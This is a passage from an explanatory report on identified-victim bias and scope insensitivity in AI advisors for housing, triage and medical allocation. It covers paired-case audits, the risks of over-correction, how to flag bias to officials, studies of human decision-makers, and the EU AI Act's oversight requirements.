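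The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, which saw only the last three turns while the rules used running totals. Another fixed rule, which chose among the six most productive recipients, scored 17.0, lower than every model, so a formula's performance depends on its design. The main advantage of a formula is stability. Shi and colleagues could change how the models allocated tasks by using threats, temptations or a limit on answer length, which wouldn't affect a formula with fixed weights.

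### An audit with paired cases

An agency can test any of these corrections with pairs of files that differ in only one respect.

| What differs between the two files | What a sound advisor does |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Gives the same advice |
| One has an extra neutral sentence, such as the date a clerk opened the file | Gives the same advice |
| The name or photograph | Gives the same advice |
| The story, with the same facts about need | Gives the same advice |
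| The order of the options | Gives the same advice |
| The number of people helped | Changes its advice once the number is large enough |
| The chance that treatment works | Changes its advice once the difference is large enough |

The unchanged files show how often the advice varies at random. The neutral sentence shows whether extra text changes the advice regardless of its content, as Zhang's results suggest it might. Without these two checks, an agency could mistake a model's erratic behavior for bias.

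The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Suppose an auditor adds a touching story to one file in each of 1,000 pairs, and the advice differs in 40 of them. If the story helped in 20 pairs and hurt in 20, the changes are probably random. If it helped in 30 and hurt in 10, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time. Aljohani and colleagues similarly report shifts towards more urgent and less urgent ratings separately, because an average can hide both.

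Hospitals also need to break results down by type of case, because looking only at the overall figure would miss where the danger is greatest. In Young and Matthews's study, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man across all pairs whose ratings differed. Among patients with chest pain, it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10.

An auditor must also check accuracy, because an advisor that gave every patient the same rating would pass all the tests that require the same advice and still be useless. The pairs that should produce different advice reveal this failure.

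Those pairs can also provide separate estimates of k and α. The test suggested earlier, which enlarges a group until the advisor prefers it to one named patient, measures the two together. Repeating it with a different chance of survival for the patient separates them. Suppose treatment would certainly save everyone in the group, and the advice switches at about seven people when the patient has a 0.6 chance of survival and at about 27 when the patient has a 0.9 chance. If the advisor treats probabilities proportionally,

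α = ln(0.9 / 0.6) / ln(27 / 7) ≈ 0.3

k = 7^0.3 / 0.6 ≈ 3

This advisor has both biases. If it had neither, it would prefer the group in both tests even if the group had only one person, because saving one person for certain is better than a 0.6 or 0.9 chance of saving one. An auditor should repeat the measurement with different kinds of need, since an advisor may treat a sick child and an evicted family differently.

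### Correcting too far

A correction designed for one model can create the opposite bias in another. In Raiyan's main experiment, GPT-5.2 gave statistical victims 68 cents more than identified children without any correction. Telling such a model to favour larger numbers could make it neglect an identified patient. Raiyan judged that the warning corrected only GPT-OSS-20B, because that model then gave less to the identified child. But it had shown no clear preference for that child in the main experiment, so the warning may have biased it against the child.

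Instructions to maximise total benefit carry a similar risk. Shi and colleagues found that most models already favoured productivity over equality. Pushing them further could harm people who are expensive to help, such as patients with rare diseases. In the triage tests described earlier, utilitarian instructions also made several models worse at applying the protocol.

Dividing out a measured premium is especially risky. Suppose an audit finds k = 3 and the agency divides every named patient's score by three. If the supplier then updates the model and k falls to 1, the agency will still be dividing by three, and each named patient will count a third as much as an unnamed one. A named patient with a 0.6 chance of rescue would rank below an unnamed patient with a 0.25 chance. It is safer to leave identity out of the formula and to repeat the audit whenever the model, its instructions or its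 temperature changes.

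## Flagging the bias to the person who decides

An agency can flag the bias to the official instead of correcting it. This suits cases where the value judgment is disputed or the official knows something that isn't in the file. But flagging is worthwhile only if it improves decisions, and warnings about these biases have had mixed results.

### What a flag could contain

Suppose a housing office has the queue described earlier, in which 40 tied households compete for the last ten flats. A caseworker asks the office to move a family from lower down the list to the top and attaches a touching letter. The official who decides could see a flag like this one.

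| Part of the flag | What the official sees |
|---|---|
| Advice with and without the story | The advisor recommends a flat for this family in 14 of 20 runs with the letter and 6 of 20 without it. |
| People displaced | One other household will not get a flat. Each of the 40 tied households will have a 22.5% chance instead of 25%. |
| Reason for the exception | Name the fact that justifies the move. (After the official answers: seven other households share this fact.) |

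The advisor has to run each version many times because its answers vary at random. One run of each would provide almost no evidence, but a gap as large as 14 to 6 would appear only about 3% of the time if the letter had no effect. The version without the letter should still list the family's needs. Otherwise the advisor may blame the story for a change that the facts justify.

The flag should also express the loss as one household, because a fall of 2.5 percentage points sounds trivial. If the fact that justifies the exception is also true of seven other households, the official has a reason to move all eight or none.

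### Teaching people about the bias

A general warning takes less work than a flag for each case. Small and colleagues tested one in their first Rokia experiment. Before the appeal, half of the 121 participants read that people typically react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example. The warning cut the average gift to Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36. Gifts after the statistical letter hardly changed, at $1.17 without the warning and $1.26 with it.

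The lesson therefore removed most of the gap by making people less generous. It didn't noticeably change how upset or sympathetic they said they were, so they may have felt the same sympathy but relied on it less. A follow-up with 99 people tested whether the wording mattered. Some read that people react more strongly to individuals, and others that people react less strongly to statistics. Average gifts in the four groups ranged from $1.00 to $1.43. There were no reliable differences, but with about 25 people per group, only a large difference could have been detected.

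Maier and colleagues repeated the teaching experiment by Small and colleagues, using imaginary donations, and found no preference for the identified victim and no reliable effect of the lesson. Since a warning can't remove a bias that people don't have, an agency should check whether its staff favor identified victims before training them to resist doing so.

In *Thinking, good and bad?*, Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2022) tried asking people to think harder instead. They asked 245 Israeli students how much of a possible 100-shekel raffle prize they would give to one sick child or to eight. Without further instructions, students pledged an average of 65 shekels to the single child and 39 to the group. The average pledge to the single child fell to 50 shekels when students were told to rely only on rational considerations, and to 44 when they first rated how much empathy, identification,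 the number of children and the scope of the problem should count.

Neither instruction made the students pledge significantly more to eight children than to one. The general instruction raised the share willing to give something to the group from 73% to 95%. Having people rate the number of children as a consideration, which is close to what a flag would do, left that share at 70%.

These results are discouraging for charities. Small and colleagues point out that the money people send to a famous victim might not go to anyone else if the appeal lost its force. But when an official with a fixed budget turns down one patient, the money stays available for others. If the official also decides how large the budget should be, though, learning to distrust touching cases may lead them to refuse the patient and fund nothing else instead.

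Statistics can have the same effect as a lesson about the bias. In another experiment by Small and colleagues, with 159 people, participants gave Rokia an average of $2.38 when they saw only her story and $1.43 when they also saw figures on African food shortages. Those figures described millions of people the gift would not reach. A count of the households that an exception would displace is more relevant, because the decision affects those households.

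### Showing the options side by side

A flag can also change the display so that the official compares the options directly. Kogut and Ritov (2005) tested this in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* with 185 students who had just earned 20 shekels. The students read about one sick child, seven others, or both. They saw the name, age and picture of each child they read about, and treating the one child cost the same as treating the seven. The table gives the average gifts in shekels and the scope exponent they imply.

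| What students saw | One child | Seven children | Total | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of the appeals | 9.50 | 5.60 | – | −0.27 |
| Both, and could give to both | 2.45 | 3.04 | 5.49 | 0.11 |
| Both, but could give to only one | 2.29 | 5.29 | 7.58 | 0.43 |

When students compared the two appeals and had to choose one, they favoured the group, reversing the preference for the single child. When they could give to both, more than half of those who gave anything split their money equally, although each shekel for the group would have gone towards saving seven lives instead of one. Students who saw both appeals also gave less in total than students who saw only the single child. An agency should therefore ask the official to choose one option, because an official who can divide the money may split it equally.

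The preference for a single child that Kogut and Ritov started from may not be real. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, the large 2024 replication of their related experiment, did not find one. The evidence is better that people respond to numbers when they can compare groups. In *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving*, Garinther, Arrow and Razavi (2021) showed 1,348 people several appeals for groups of up to 12. People gave more to the larger groups, whether they saw the appeals in order of size or at random.

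#### What comparison leaves in place

Two of Erlandsson's studies are closer to an official's task, because participants chose which medical project to carry out. One concerned children with cancer and the other Covid-19 patients. Only 13% of participants in each study chose to treat one identified patient instead of three unidentified ones. But when both projects would treat three patients, 73% chose the identified patients in the cancer study and 65% in the Covid-19 study.

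In the formula from the first section, most people's choices fit an identification premium above 1 but below 3^α, or between 1 and 3 if they value lives in proportion to their number. Most people therefore used identity only to break ties and otherwise chose to save more lives.

Showing options side by side should therefore help more with budgets than with rankings. In a ranking, each option usually helps one person, and a vivid story in one file can still sway the official's choice. For rankings, the official also needs to see the advice with and without the story.

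Comparison also doesn't always remove psychophysical numbing. When both of Erlandsson's projects would treat six patients, about 80% of people preferred treating six out of six to treating six out of 100. In one study, 46% still preferred treating four out of four to treating six out of 100. In another, 38% preferred treating four out of five. A flag should therefore leave out the total number in need unless it affects somebody's risk or the number helped.

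The preference for helping people now was stronger when people compared projects side by side. About 80% chose to treat four patients immediately rather than six a year later, although people who read about only one of these projects rated them about equally. If officials respond similarly, showing them options side by side could hurt prevention programmes, whose beneficiaries aren't ill yet.

A display can also provoke resistance. *Influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making* reports three experiments in which people allocated vaccines. In two of them, identifying a single person either made no difference or reduced willingness to give that person a vaccine. The reductions appeared to come from emotional reactance, or annoyance at feeling pushed. An official who learns that a letter influenced the advice might similarly give the family lower priority because they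 sent it.

### Asking about one person first

In unit asking, donors first say how much they would give to help one person, and then how much they would give to help the whole group. Christopher Hsee and colleagues introduced the method in 2013, expecting people to want their second answer to be consistent with the first.

*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) tested unit asking on 984 Americans. Participants imagined getting an email from a kindergarten that wanted to buy Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. People who were asked only about the 20 children offered $47 on average. Those who first said what they would give to one child offered $90 for the 20.

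Unlike the lesson about Rokia, unit asking made people more generous towards a group. It also raised gifts in all three later studies that tested its effect on them. But all the money was imaginary, and the answers varied so widely that the method explained only 1.5% of the variation in the first study. Adding a girl's photograph made no reliable difference to the gifts, with or without unit asking.

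In the same series of studies, people offered more if they rated their feelings before deciding how much to give. A caseworker's form probably shouldn't have a question about how distressing a case is before the one about what the client should get.

An official with a fixed budget can't double every grant, but could use unit asking to check whether their valuations are consistent. Suppose the official would spend £40,000 to save one patient from a disease. The advisor then asks about a programme that would save 20 similar patients, and the official offers £90,000. At £40,000 per patient, the programme would be worth £800,000. The two answers imply a scope exponent of ln(90/40) / ln(20), or about 0.27. The official can then lower the first figure, raise the second or explain the difference.

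The advisor could also ask doctors whether they would make the same decision for 100 patients like the one in front of them. Redelmeier and Tversky found that doctors treat individuals and groups differently, which suggests that this question would be useful. However, Kogut and Ritov note that Michael DeKay and colleagues failed to reproduce this result in two later papers. The question is still a reasonable check on a doctor's consistency, but an agency shouldn't expect it to change many decisions.

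### How advice changes decisions

A flag adds information to a decision, and information can favour one set of values over another. Pokharel and colleagues describe an experiment by Amanda Kube and colleagues (2022) in which 458 online participants acted as housing caseworkers. They chose between the same ten pairs of households as the language models described earlier. Some saw only facts about the households, while others also saw whether each had a low, medium or high risk of becoming homeless again within two years.

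Participants tended to favour either the household at greater risk or the one with better prospects. Seeing the predictions moved undecided people towards the household with better prospects and strengthened the existing approach of the others, so the same facts pushed people further apart. Showing officials a count of displaced households might also divide them, making those who already care about totals stricter and those who feel bound to their client look harder for reasons to help.

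These participants were members of the public, and experienced caseworkers may react differently. Still, an agency can't assume a flag is neutral just because it makes no recommendation. A flag that shows only who would lose from an exception weighs against granting it, so the flag should also show what the family would gain.

#### Answers and prompts to reflect

The Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began as a unit of the British government, tested whether a language model could reduce its users' biases. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports on 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no AI, one could consult a chatbot, and one had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. A fourth group also had to message a chatbot, but theirs was instructed to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

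The table compares people without AI with those who had to consult the ordinary chatbot.

| Bias | How BIT measured it | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Extra share who kept a worse meeting room after paying $300 instead of $30 | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Extra share who switched to a less reliable route after one bad trip | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Rise in the median estimate of daily US births after seeing a random 50,000 instead of 100 | 24,000 | 2,000 |

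The reflective chatbot did not significantly reduce the sunk-cost effect, and its users showed more outcome bias than users of the ordinary chatbot. This is evidence against flags, which also leave the conclusion to the official. But the reflective chatbot did make people more consistent across two versions of the trolley problem, at least when they saw the switch version first. Giving an answer may work better when there is a correct one, while prompting reflection may work better when people have to decide what they value.

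The chatbot's benefits didn't last. When BIT removed it and gave people new problems involving sunk costs or decoys, the groups did equally well. An agency would probably need to flag the bias in every case, because officials may not apply the lesson to the next one.

The trial didn't test scope insensitivity or identified victims, and many people dropped out. Without AI, 94% of participants finished, compared with 70% with the compulsory chatbot and 65% with the reflective one. Those who stayed may have been more patient or careful, which could make the chatbots look more effective than they were.

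### Following, ignoring and overriding

The decoy test in the same trial shows how advice can create a bias. BIT offered people a cheap online magazine subscription or a more expensive one that combined online access with the printed magazine. Half of them also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same price as the combined one. Without AI, the decoy did not make the combined subscription more popular, but it did among people who had to consult the chatbot. The chatbot could explain that the decoy pushed people towards the combined subscription and then recommend that subscription as the most logical choice.

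An allocation advisor could warn that a photograph may influence the decision and still recommend the patient in the photograph. An official who trusts the advice might take the warning as proof that the advisor has already corrected for that influence. The advisor should therefore state whether its recommendation includes a correction.

Officials also reject advice. Pokharel and colleagues cite research by Anna Kawakami and colleagues in which child-welfare workers rejected an algorithm's recommendations when they thought these didn't fit the circumstances, despite pressure from their institution to conform. As in housing, counting these overrides doesn't show how many were justified.

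Frequent warnings are easy to ignore. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the drug-safety alerts that hospital computers showed them. Some of those overrides were justified, but doctors who dismiss most alerts can easily dismiss an important one.

Flags about bias could have the same problem. Suppose a moving letter improperly changes the advice in 20 of 1,000 housing cases. A flag that catches 80% of these and wrongly marks 10% of the others would appear 114 times and be right 16 times. Checking them all at five minutes each would take nine and a half hours. An agency can reduce this time by showing a flag only when removing the story would change who gets help.

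### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they triage emergency patients, set priorities for sending ambulances, or are used by public authorities to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including housing assistance.

The law requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

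Showing officials the advice with and without a story would be one way to help them interpret it, but the Act doesn't require this. Its oversight rules also don't require officials to record why they overrode the advice, so an agency that wants reasons has to ask for them.

Under the Act as passed, these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. An agency planning a purchase should check which date now applies to its system.

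### When a flag is useless

Reading a flag takes time. In BIT's trial, the median participant who had to consult the ordinary chatbot took almost ten minutes to finish, compared with six minutes without AI. A few extra minutes are acceptable when deciding on a housing exception, but not for a responder using the Ten Second Triage Tool. An emergency service therefore has to decide beforehand how its advisor weighs one patient against four. It can then use flags in training exercises and in reviews after an incident.

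A flag is also useless if the person who sees it can't change the decision. When a court ordered OPTN to rank Sarah Murnaghan with the adults, a warning to the staff who entered her record could not have changed her place on the list. Some Los Angeles policymakers described staff who had to comply when a politician intervened for a client. The agency should then tell the judge or politician how many other people the exception would affect, ideally before they decide.
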